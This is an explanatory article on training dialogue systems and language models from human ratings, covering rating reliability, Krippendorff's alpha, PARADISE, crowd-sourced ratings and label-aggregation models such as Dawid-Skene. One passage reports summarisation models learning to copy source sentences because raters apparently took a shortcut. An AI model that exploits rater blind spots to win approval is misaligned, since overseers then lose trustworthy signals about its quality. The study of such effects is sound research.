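# Learning from human ratings of interactions with machines, and how far crowd-sourced ratings can be trusted

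## What a rating of an interaction is, and why it is often the only feedback

Telephone information lines, translation services and chatbots can improve by learning from how their exchanges with people turn out. Often no program can compute whether an exchange went well, so developers ask people to rate it, either the user who took part or a stranger paid to judge the result. Researchers have collected these ratings since the 1990s, first to compare telephone systems and later to train them. Since 2019 they have used ratings to train large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

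*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) includes a short telephone call that shows what a rating is and how it can go wrong. A paid test caller to a restaurant information line for Cambridge, England, is told to find an expensive restaurant serving English food and get its phone number and address. The caller asks for such a restaurant, and the system suggests Cote. The caller asks for the phone number, hears it, says thank you and hangs up. Neither the caller nor the system has mentioned the address, so the call is a failure according to the instructions. The caller, having received everything he or she asked for, rates it a success.

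The caller's verdict is a subjective rating, meaning a person's own judgement of an interaction or an output. The verdict from the instruction sheet is objective success, which a researcher or a program can check against a task known in advance, without asking anyone. Here the caller's rating is fairer to the system, which answered every question it got. The call failed the objective check because the caller forgot to ask for the restaurant's address. The same Cambridge laboratory had run into this problem before. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) counts a dialogue as successful if the system provided all the information the user asked for, and by that definition the caller is right. A paid caller has no use for the address, and so has little reason to notice that it is missing. In the laboratory's experience, at least 20 percent of calls failed the check because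 paid callers had strayed from their instructions.

### Why the objective check disappears outside the laboratory

The objective check works only if somebody knows what the caller wanted. In a laboratory the researchers know, because they wrote the task or because the "caller" is a simulation that draws its goal at random from a database. Members of the public call for their own purposes and do not tell the researchers beforehand what those are. Su and colleagues contrast this with the usual test problems of machine learning, such as games or balancing a pole, where a few lines of code can establish whether an attempt succeeded. They point out that in dialogue even the meaning of "success" is ambiguous. A transcript does not always settle the matter, because someone who hangs up after hearing one phone number may be satisfied or may have given up on the rest.

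Even when the user's goal is known, there may be nothing to check the result against. If a user wants a funny story or a pleasant manner, the quality exists only in somebody's judgement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, took on tasks of this kind at the AI company OpenAI, such as continuing a passage of fiction in vividly descriptive language. Engineers had long used formulas in place of judgement, for instance by counting the words that a machine's summary shares with one a person wrote, but such formulas often measure poorly what people want from a text. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explain that one sentence has many valid translations, and people judge each of them differently depending on context and on who they are,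 so there is no well-defined quality function for a formula to approximate.

Some tasks provide feedback other than ratings. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests, and developers now train language models directly on these checks. Ratings matter most for tasks without such checks. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, treats training on checks as a separate stage from training on human preferences, which deals largely with style and with subtle likes and dislikes that are hard to quantify.

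A further difficulty is that somebody using a translation service sees only one translation and can judge only that one. Kreutzer and colleagues call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, because a gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever paid and nothing about the others. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words and an output 100 words long, there are 30,000 to the power of 100 possible outputs. A three-star rating applies to only one of them and doesn't show what would have earned five. Commercial systems make the problem worse because they normally show the output they compute to be the most likely, to spare users the inferior ones, so the alternatives never receive a rating.

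Users may not give even a single rating. Su and colleagues remark that real users are often unwilling to prolong a call to give feedback. Developers can instead use implicit feedback, inferring satisfaction from users' behaviour rather than asking them. For example, a user was probably content with a translation they copied unchanged, and probably not with one they rewrote. This avoids interrupting users, but developers have to guess what the behaviour meant.

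### How a rating becomes a training signal

A system can learn from a verdict only once the verdict is a number. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and its basic vocabulary fits the restaurant line well. The *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its next action. Once the caller has said "expensive" and "English", the policy determines whether the system names a restaurant or asks which part of town the caller prefers. The *reward* is the number that training tries to make as large as possible. The Cambridge group gave 20 points for a successful call and none for a failed one, then took off a point for every turn to keep calls short:

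reward = 20 × success − number of turns

Here success is 1 or 0, and a turn is one utterance by the system plus the caller's reply. The call about Cote has three turns, so it scores 17 if success is based on the caller's rating and −3 if it is based on the instruction sheet. The system would therefore learn opposite things from the same call, and a policy trained on the stricter measure might learn to read out addresses that nobody had requested. The designers, rather than the callers, chose the number 20, which makes one success count as much as avoiding twenty turns.

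Training takes more calls than people will rate, so developers fit a second program, called a *reward model*, to the interactions that people did rate. It predicts the ratings of new interactions, and these predictions replace the missing ratings. Su and colleagues built one that prompted callers for a rating only when its prediction was uncertain.

The same terms apply to language models. The policy is the language model itself, and its actions are the successive pieces of text it produces. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge samples of the model's writing, fitted a reward model to the judgements, and trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For the fiction task, the researchers collected 5,000 judgements and then trained the policy on two million generated continuations,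 or 400 for each judgement. This makes the quality of ratings important, because a mistake that the reward model learns from its raters continues to shape the policy long after they have finished.

### Forms of rating, and where researchers bought them

The simplest rating is a yes or a no. Su and colleagues asked their callers "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" and used the answer unaltered. A yes/no question is quick to answer and easy to turn into a reward, but it cannot distinguish a call that went very well from one that was barely adequate. A scale can capture that difference, and in the 2015 experiments Su and colleagues also had callers rate the dialogue's success on a six-point scale. However, people use scales differently, and one person's four may be another's five.

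In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs instead of scoring them on a scale. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four, after finding in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained absolute scores. The reward model is then trained to score the chosen text above the others. A comparison does not show whether the chosen output is good, since the better of two may still be bad. It also requires someone to look at more than one output, which ordinary users of a translation service or a telephone line do not do. At first, therefore, comparisons came mainly from people hired to make them.

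For much of the period after 2005, researchers hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It opened for testing on 2 November 2005, according to the early AWS blog post *Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, and operated until September 2026, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Amazon's *FAQs* says that "requesters" posted tasks, "workers" chose which to do, and requesters then had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it. Pay could be as low as one cent a task, and Columbia University's *MTurk Tutorial Apr 2020* (2020) cites research that put the median wage at about two dollars an hour. Requesters could restrict a task to workers with a good record, such as an approval rate of 95 percent, the example Amazon gave. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* defines this rate as the percentage of a worker's submitted assignments that requesters had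 approved. Workers with fewer than 100 submissions were counted as having 100 percent, so the filter let beginners through unless the requester also required a minimum number of approved tasks. The filter was weaker still for ratings of an interaction, because a requester can identify and reject a wrong transcription but has no correct answer to "were you satisfied?" and so can't tell a careless yes from a sincere one.

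### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

Ratings, whether paid for or volunteered, can be unreliable, meaning that repeating the exercise would give different numbers. They can also be invalid, meaning that they measure something other than what the researcher wanted to know. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) describes reliability as a question of whether the data reflect properties of the material that other people could agree on, or only the quirks of whoever judged it. Researchers test this by having several people judge the same items independently. Inter-rater reliability is how far these people agree with each other, and intra-rater reliability is how far one person agrees with their own earlier judgment when they rate an item again.

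Agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are valid. Suppose a hundred test callers all forget to ask for the address and all report success. Their ratings agree completely, but all hundred are wrong about whether the callers got what the task required. Ziegler and colleagues worried about a similar problem in their own results. They had trained a model on judgements from workers at the labelling company Scale AI, and then used workers from the same company to evaluate it. A good score would show that the model had learned to please these workers, but not that the workers' judgements captured what the researchers cared about.

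The two failures come from two kinds of error. Random error differs from rater to rater, because one is tired, another misreads a line and a third hits the wrong key. Such mistakes cancel when enough people judge the same item. If each rater is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is right 78 percent of the time and a majority vote of nine 90 percent. Shared bias is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction, so collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer look more certain. On an item where only 30 percent of raters notice the fault, a majority vote of nine is wrong 90 percent of the time.

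Su and colleagues attribute the unreliable feedback from callers to the restaurant line partly to inattention, which produces inconsistent answers, and partly to callers forgetting some of the requirements. Those who forget mostly err towards answering "success", so adding more callers of the same kind would not correct the error.

Ziegler and colleagues found what looks like a shared bias among raters in their summarisation experiments. After training on 60,000 human judgements, their models had learned to copy whole sentences from the source article, skipping irrelevant opening material. The raters preferred the results even to summaries written by people. Some raters may have taken a shortcut, since their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and they did not need to check a copied sentence for accuracy. If so, their errors were systematic rather than random,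 and the models learned the shortcut as well as the raters' standards.

### Reading Krippendorff's alpha

The obvious way to express inter-rater reliability is the percentage of items on which two people agree. Hayes and Krippendorff reject it because it lacks a meaningful zero. Two raters who say "success" to nine calls in ten without listening to any of them will still agree on 82 percent of calls, since both say yes on 81 percent and both say no on 1 percent. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this by comparing the disagreement the raters show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

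alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their agreement is at chance level. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through a small case with two raters, Meg and Owen, and ten items. We can think of the items as telephone calls, each rated 1 for success or 0 for failure.

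| Calls | Meg's rating | Owen's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 7, 8 and 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

Meg and Owen differ on calls 1, 3, 6 and 9, so the observed disagreement is 4 out of 10, or 0.400. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from all twenty, without replacement, differ. Fourteen of the ratings are 0s and six are 1s, so this probability is (14/20 × 6/19) + (6/20 × 14/19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442, or 0.095. Although the two raters agree on 60 percent of the calls, their agreement is hardly better than chance.

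This is because both raters give mostly 0s, and people who mostly give the same answer will often agree by chance. If their six agreements had been three successes and three failures, the pooled ratings would have contained ten of each, the expected disagreement would have risen to 0.526, and the same 60 percent agreement would have given an alpha of 0.24. If every rating is a 1, the observed and expected disagreement are both zero and alpha is undefined. This matters for systems that work well, because nearly all their ratings are successes and a few failures can then change alpha a great deal.

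When raters use a scale, alpha can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people graded newspaper articles from 0 to 3. Treating the grades as unordered labels, so that 2 against 3 counts as much as 0 against 3, gives an alpha of 0.48. Treating them as ranks gives 0.76, because most disagreements were only one step apart. An alpha for star ratings is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they computed.

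Social scientists commonly treat data with an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable, and data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 as supporting only tentative conclusions. Ratings of machine output often fall short of these levels. Kreutzer and colleagues note that agreement on translation quality has traditionally been low, especially among raters who are not professionals. Raters can disagree without being careless. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, knowing exactly what they were looking for, they agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. Alpha cannot separate honest differences of taste from inattention, and it rises when raters share a bias.

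Krippendorff's alpha requires at least two ratings of the same item, so it excludes any item with only one. When someone telephones a machine, the caller is the only person on the call, so there is only one rating from someone who took part. Researchers can play a recording to other people and compute alpha for their ratings, but those people are rating a call they didn't make.

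## Predicting user satisfaction and paying crowds to rate, 1997 to 2011

In the 1990s, researchers used questionnaires to find out whether callers liked a telephone system. A poor score did not show what callers had disliked, and every new version of the system needed a new round of questionnaires. Comparisons between systems could also be inconclusive. In 1995, Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two Italian train timetable systems. One checked each detail with a direct question ("Do you want to go from Trento to Milano? Yes or No?"), while the other included the check in its next question. The direct system completed more tasks, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more. *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T's research laboratory, proposed using callers' own satisfaction to work out how much factors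 such as task completion and conversation length each mattered.

### The PARADISE formula

Callers carry out tasks that the researchers set and then fill in a questionnaire, which yields one satisfaction score per caller. The researchers also measure task success and cost from the record of each call.

To measure task success, they list the facts that caller and system must exchange, which for the trains are the departure city, arrival city, part of the day and departure time. They then compare the facts at the end of the call with those in the set task, using kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. If 79.5 percent of the facts match and chance would match 7.9 percent, kappa is (0.795 − 0.079) ÷ (1 − 0.079), or 0.777. A cost is anything the designers want to reduce, such as the total number of utterances or the number of "repair" utterances used to sort out a misunderstanding.

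Linear regression then finds the weights that bring the following formula as close as possible to the callers' satisfaction scores:

performance = α × N(kappa) − w₁ × N(cost₁) − w₂ × N(cost₂) − …

N converts each measurement into the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the average. This puts seconds, utterances and kappas on one scale, so the sizes of the weights can be compared.

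Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen callers, eight for each train system. The number of utterances dropped out, because it rose and fell almost in step with the number of repairs. That left:

performance = 0.40 × N(kappa) − 0.78 × N(repair utterances)

One caller had a kappa of 1, which is 0.73 standard deviations above the average kappa, and 10 repair utterances, which is 0.69 standard deviations below the average number of repairs. The caller's score is therefore 0.40 × 0.73 + 0.78 × 0.69, or 0.83. The table shows the same calculation for four of the sixteen callers.

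| System | Kappa | Repair utterances | Caller's satisfaction (1 to 6) | Score from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect checks | 1 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.43 |
| Direct checks | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Direct checks | 1 | 30 | 1 | −0.44 |
| Indirect checks | 0.19 | 18 | 1 | −0.61 |

Three of these callers got everything they were told to get, so a measure of success alone would score their calls equally. The formula gives them different scores, and a successful call with thirty repairs scores close to a failed one. On average, the system with indirect checks scored 0.44 and the one with direct checks scored −0.44, but with so few callers the difference was not statistically significant. The same weights can also score part of a call. When correcting a misheard departure city, the indirect approach scored 0.45 and the direct one −0.28.

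Once the weights are known, researchers can score further calls without asking for ratings. In this respect the formula is a precursor of later reward models. Walker and colleagues warned against applying a formula to other systems or tasks before researchers had fitted it to many of them and seen which factors still predicted satisfaction.

### Larsen's objections

The formula accounted for 92 percent of the variation in satisfaction in the invented data, but formulas fitted to data from real callers explained less. Larsen (2003), in *On the Usability of Spoken Dialogue Systems*, applied PARADISE to a Danish telephone banking service that 310 people had tried in 1997. The best formula, which used kappa and the accuracy of speech recognition, explained 51 percent of the variation. In four AT&T trials that Larsen cites for comparison, the figure ranged from 38 to 55 percent.

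Larsen doubted the questionnaire the method relied on. AT&T's version had nine statements, on matters such as the pace of the conversation and whether the caller would use the system again, and Larsen knew of no published evidence that the answers measured satisfaction. In *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, Larsen (2003) criticised the whole field for putting questionnaires together ad hoc and rarely validating them. The Danish results weaken the objection a little. Larsen's callers had answered a quite different questionnaire, with twenty statements that researchers in Edinburgh had developed over several rounds of testing, and the fitted formula still resembled AT&T's. Larsen concluded that either both questionnaires captured the same attitudes or PARADISE is not very sensitive to which one is used.

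The formula also assumes that satisfaction changes in a straight line with each measurement. Larsen found no hard evidence for this, and noted that curves of satisfaction against recognition accuracy are seldom straight and sometimes bend sharply at a threshold. A more serious limitation in practice is that PARADISE needs callers with set tasks, at least while researchers are fitting the weights, because kappa is an objective check.

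The banking trial also showed how poorly callers can judge their own success. Of all users, 96 percent said they had completed both tasks, but only 74 percent had. Larsen fitted the formula to 35 people who had needed an extra call because an earlier one had failed, reasoning that they at least must have noticed a problem. All 35 still said they had completed both tasks, and 21 were right. Larsen thought these misjudgments were a likely reason the formula explained only half of the variation in satisfaction, since satisfaction depends on what people believe happened. Larsen nevertheless called PARADISE a powerful tool for comparing similar systems or successive versions of one system.

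### Asking experts about each exchange

A later approach, Interaction Quality, uses neither the questionnaire nor the set task. Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes had three experts review 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a public bus information line in Pittsburgh. After each of the 4,885 exchanges, the experts rated the quality of the call up to that point from 1 to 5, and the median rating became the label. A program then learned to predict the label from signs of trouble that the system already records, such as failed speech recognition or a repeated question. These signs do not depend on what the caller wanted, so the program can score calls from people pursuing their own goals.

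Experts gave the scores instead of callers because callers' own scores vary widely. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, calls the result a less subjective version of user satisfaction. The best program Ultes tested chose the right score 54 percent of the time, averaged over the five possible scores, against 69 percent for people doing the same task. It came within one point 94 percent of the time. Putting pieces of the same call in both the training and the test data, an easy mistake to make, raised accuracy to as high as 78 percent because the programs could memorise the calls.

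Walker had used PARADISE to supply the reward for a system that learned to read out email, as early as 1998. Ultes did the same with predicted Interaction Quality, in a formula that matches the Cambridge group's except that a score replaces the yes or no:

reward = 5 × (quality − 1) − number of turns

A call that ends with a quality of 5 earns 20 points before the deduction for length, and one that ends with a 3 earns 10. In an early test, *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), Ultes, Miehle and Minker used a simpler version that gave 20 points for a quality of at least 4 and none otherwise. They trained policies on simulated calls to the bus line. Policies trained on quality completed 56.3 percent of tasks and policies trained on task success completed 45.4 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Average quality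 was low for both, at 2.0 for policies trained on quality and 1.5 for those trained on task success.

The 2020 experiments produced stronger policies. Ultes trained the predictor on bus calls and then used it as the reward in five other settings, including restaurants, hotels and laptops. Without simulated recognition errors, policies completed 98 percent of tasks under either reward, and average predicted quality was 3.48 with the quality reward and 3.31 with the success reward. With errors in 30 percent of the simulated callers' inputs, the quality reward led to 82 percent completion and predicted quality of 2.97, compared with 83 percent and 2.78 for the success reward. A system can therefore learn to complete tasks from a reward that contains no information about the task. The gain in satisfaction is less certain, because the same predictor supplied the reward and measured the quality,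 and simulated callers have no satisfaction to measure. Ultes cites an earlier experiment with real users, in *Domain-Independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (2017), as support for the general approach. Rating single exchanges also spread to commercial assistants. For *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), annotators rated turns from conversations with Amazon's Alexa in 26 domains, such as music and weather.

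### What people do when they control the reward

PARADISE and Interaction Quality both put a program between the person's judgement and the reward. Some researchers had instead let people give the reward directly while a machine was learning, assuming that people would use it as the algorithm expects, to score what the machine has just done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal tested that assumption at the MIT Media Laboratory in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), using a video game called *Sophie's Kitchen*.

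Eighteen people each taught Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. She had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Players could use the mouse at any moment to send her a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach it to a particular object by clicking on it, but they could not tell her what to do. The instructions described these rewards as feedback. Players earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie later baked on her own.

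Many players used the reward to give directions. When Sophie stood facing the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray on it. She had done nothing with either that deserved praise, so the players must have meant that she should pick up the object they rewarded. Eight players gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object she had last used. The learning algorithm could not interpret hints, so it credited each reward to whatever had just happened.

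The rewards were also mostly positive, at 69.8 percent on average, and most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was doing much right. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may have wanted to encourage her, as one would a child, or may have given up on criticism because she did not visibly react to it. Either way, a reward of 0.5 from such a teacher does not mean that the action was better than average.

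The researchers had expected players to tire and send fewer rewards as the game went on, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, as people saw that their rewards were having an effect. Players also stopped using the object clicks once they noticed that these made no difference. A standard reinforcement learner treats the reward as a fixed property of its surroundings, whereas these players kept changing how they gave it. They still taught well enough that all but one got Sophie to bake the cake. The percentages are rough, since they come from only 18 players, whose experience of machine learning was above average.

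### Seven hundred strangers read the transcripts

Studies with 18 or even 310 participants take a long time to arrange, and Mechanical Turk offered researchers a much larger pool. Yang, Li and colleagues describe *Collection of User Judgments on Spoken Dialog System with Crowdsourcing* (2010) as the first attempt to use it for judging spoken dialogue systems. They posted the transcripts of 11,000 calls to the Pittsburgh bus line. For each call, a worker answered five questions: whether the caller's wishes were clear, whether the system had provided the information, whether it had behaved as expected, whether it was a good system overall, and which of several categories of success or failure the call belonged to. About 700 workers did the work in 45 days. The researchers approved 8,394 of the ratings and paid $350, about four cents for each approved rating.

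They admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 98 percent, and then checked their answers against a set of rules. They rejected a rating if the worker had spent less than 15 seconds on it or had given identical answers to many calls, for example more than 20. The answers to the two questions about success had to agree with each other and with the output of a simple program that sorted calls by stock phrases in the log, such as the one that marks a delivered result. When an answer broke one of these consistency rules, a member of the team read the call and approved the rating if the case was ambiguous.

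Yang and colleagues found that the approved ratings matched the program's categories reasonably well, and took this as partial evidence that the workers were reliable. The evidence is weak, because they had already used agreement with the program to decide which ratings to approve. Approving ratings this way could also penalise careful readers. When one user hung up halfway through a call, the program classified the call as incomplete, but some workers counted it as a success because the system had been on course to complete the task. The team approved ratings of that kind, but some workers complained about other rejections.

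A separate test avoided the circularity. Three groups of 16 workers each judged 30 calls, and the researchers kept every answer. They measured agreement with a kappa statistic that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement averaged above 0.6 on the category of success and above 0.4 on whether the system had provided the information, but was below 0.3 on whether the system behaved as expected and whether it was good overall. The pattern was nearly the same in all three groups, although one of them judged a different set of calls. Workers reading transcripts agreed more about what had happened in a call than about how good the system was. Yang and colleagues suspected that raters cared about different things and had different expectations, and they questioned whether an average satisfaction score meant much. In the main collection, each call had only one rater, so ratings of the same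 call could not be combined.

### Crowd workers make the calls

The Cambridge laboratory wanted ratings from people who had taken part in the conversation. Jurčíček, Keizer and colleagues, in *Real user evaluation of spoken dialogue systems using Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2011), first had workers call its restaurant line through a web page. Internet providers blocked some connections, headsets caused trouble, and most callers were outside the United States and spoke little English. A toll-free American telephone number solved these problems and brought in about 120 calls a day. To stop workers from rating calls they had not made, the system read out a code at the end of each conversation, and the rating form opened only when the worker entered it.

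The researchers had already tested the same three versions of the system on 17 people in Cambridge, with a supervisor present to explain how to rate consistently and to check that they followed their tasks. This time, 140 crowd workers called without supervision. The versions differed in whether the system kept several guesses about what the caller had said or only the most likely one, and in whether it worded its replies using templates or rules it had learned. Besides asking callers the laboratory's usual question about success, the researchers used transcripts to determine what each caller had actually requested and whether the system had supplied it. The table gives the percentage of successful calls by each measure.

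| Version | Crowd: callers' verdict | Crowd: check against requests | Supervised: callers' verdict | Supervised: check against requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses, templates | 64.3 | 44.8 | 65.3 | 42.0 |
| One guess, templates | 67.4 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 42.5 |
| Several guesses, learned wording | 56.2 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 55.7 |

The versions rank in the same order in both groups on the check against requests, and in both groups the version with learned wording does significantly better than the one with several guesses and templates. Jurčíček and colleagues concluded that crowd trials can give reliable results, but the support for this comes much more from the transcripts than from the ratings. The version that did best on the check came last in both groups by the callers' own verdicts, although most of the differences between verdicts are within the margin of error.

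The callers also rated generously. The researchers inspected 30 rated calls and found that every call marked as a failure had failed, but so had many marked as successes. The supervised volunteers in Cambridge gave ratings about as high as the crowd's, though supervision did seem to keep them to their instructions. The crowd's success rate was 15 to 18 percentage points lower when measured against the task sheet instead of the callers' actual requests. For the supervised callers, the two measures differed by about six points at most.

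Payments to callers came to $0.20 a call in the crowd trial, compared with $0.80 in Cambridge, where recruiting alone had taken several weeks. But about half of the crowd workers made fewer than three calls and three made more than 40, so a few people could dominate the average rating.

### Hired callers and real ones

Workers and volunteers both carried out tasks that someone else had set. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, showed how much that can matter. It compared systems from different laboratories on the Pittsburgh bus line, first with speech researchers who followed set scenarios and then with members of the public who needed a bus. The team judged success by hand in both tests, so generous raters do not explain the difference in success between them.

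| System | Tasks completed in the controlled test | Tasks completed in live use |
|---|---|---|
| SYS1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| SYS3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| SYS4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

SYS3 won the controlled test by a wide margin but lost its lead in live use. Speech recognition errors seem to have been the main cause. SYS3 and SYS4 misrecognised about 28 percent of words in the controlled test, but with the public the error rate rose to 42.5 percent for SYS3 and only 35.7 percent for SYS4. SYS4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably made the public's answers easier to recognise. The researchers who called in the controlled test may have depended less on such prompting. The public also spoke in shorter phrases and made shorter calls, perhaps because they were less patient.

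Success was hard to define, even with real callers and expert judges. If someone asks for a bus to the airport from a stop that doesn't have one, "No" is a correct answer, but suggesting a two-block walk to another stop is better. Black and colleagues asked whether success should be a matter of degree, and observed that a precise definition matters most to developers who train systems by reinforcement learning.

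By 2011, researchers had concluded from the crowd studies that Mechanical Turk was a cheap source of judgements, consistent enough for comparing systems. A comparison can still be valid when raters are generous, as long as they are equally generous to every system. Learning from the ratings, which the Cambridge laboratory tried next, was a harder test, because whenever a worker marks a failed call as a success, the system is rewarded for what it did wrong.

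## Correcting for unreliable raters, 2008 to 2013

The simplest way to reduce random error in ratings is to ask several people about the same item. Language researchers first tried this on tasks where they could compare the crowd's answers with those of experts. For *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues posted five such tasks on Mechanical Turk and bought ten answers for every item.

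The task closest to a subjective rating used 100 newspaper headlines. Workers scored each headline from 0 to 100 for six emotions and from −100 to 100 for how positive it was overall. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured the correlation between a person's scores and the average of five experts' scores. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Across the six emotions, the correlation averaged 0.58 for a single expert and 0.42 for a single worker. The researchers then averaged the workers' scores in groups of up to ten and looked for the smallest group that did as well as one expert.

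| Emotion | One expert | Average of ten workers | Workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

Across all seven scores, the averaged ratings of four workers were on average as good as one expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the crowd, because averaging several experts' ratings would have improved their scores too.

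The other four tasks had answers that experts could mark right or wrong, or nearly so. When ten workers voted on whether one sentence follows from another, their vote was right 89.7 percent of the time, while experts agree with each other on 91 to 96 percent of such pairs. Another task asked which sense of "president" a passage used. The workers' vote differed from the official answer on one of 177 passages, which was about an Egyptian president's visit to Libya. The official answer wrongly labeled him the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

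The 21,690 answers cost $25.82 in total. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues credit these results with driving the widespread use of crowd workers in language research (*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, 2026). In their survey, 47 of the 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds had used Mechanical Turk.

### How much a vote helps

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out what a majority vote should achieve in theory. Suppose five raters judge a call independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all five are, or exactly four, or exactly three:

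p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.7 the three terms are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309, so the vote is right about 84 percent of the time. The gain depends heavily on p. Raters who are right 90 percent of the time reach 97 percent with three votes, and further votes add little. When raters are right only 40 percent of the time, a vote of five is right 32 percent of the time, worse than asking one person.

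A plain vote also wastes information when some raters are better than others. If three raters are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 78.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the best of them alone. Snow and colleagues therefore weighted the votes. In the simplest version, a rater's weight is the logarithm of the odds of being right:

weight = log(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

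The three raters get weights of 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, so the best rater outvotes the other two combined. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Snow and colleagues used a fuller version with separate weights for each answer. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence pairs, and by 3.4 points on a task of judging which of two events came first.

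To set these weights, they measured each worker's accuracy by comparing the worker's answers with experts' answers on some of the items. Developers of a telephone line seldom have such expert answers.

### The Dawid and Skene model

Medical statistics already had a method that did not need expert answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where several doctors may take a history from the same patient and write down different answers. The doctors' error rates would be easy to calculate if the true answers were known. Since they are not, the method starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each doctor's error rates from it, uses those rates to weigh the doctors' answers and improve the guess, and repeats.

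Their model describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, a table giving the probability of each possible answer for each possible truth. When calls are rated only as successes or failures, two numbers determine the table: how often the rater says "success" for calls that succeeded, and how often the rater says it for calls that failed. The model also includes the share of all calls that succeed. It assumes that every call has one true answer and that, given this answer, raters make mistakes independently of one another.

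This invented example has three raters and eight calls, so it can be worked out by hand. A 1 means success and a 0 means failure.

| Calls | Ann | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first guess is that the majority is right, which makes four calls successes and four failures. Measured against that guess, the raters have these records:

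| Rater | Says "success" when the call succeeded | Says "success" when the call failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Ben | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cal | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Now we can judge each call again. Ann rated call 8 a failure, while Ben and Cal rated it a success. For each possible truth, we multiply its share of all calls by the probability that each rater would have answered as they did:

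if the call succeeded: 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.070

if the call failed: 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125

The probability that call 8 succeeded is 0.070 ÷ (0.070 + 0.125), or 0.36, so the model classifies it as a failure even though most raters called it a success. Ben and Cal each called half of the failures successes, so their agreement on "success" is weak evidence. The same calculation gives calls 2 to 5 a 16 percent chance of having succeeded.

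The model classes calls 1, 6 and 7 as certain successes because Ann rated them successes and has never rated a failure as a success. Four failures are too few to show that she never would. Researchers usually add a small number to every count so that the model never treats a rater as infallible.

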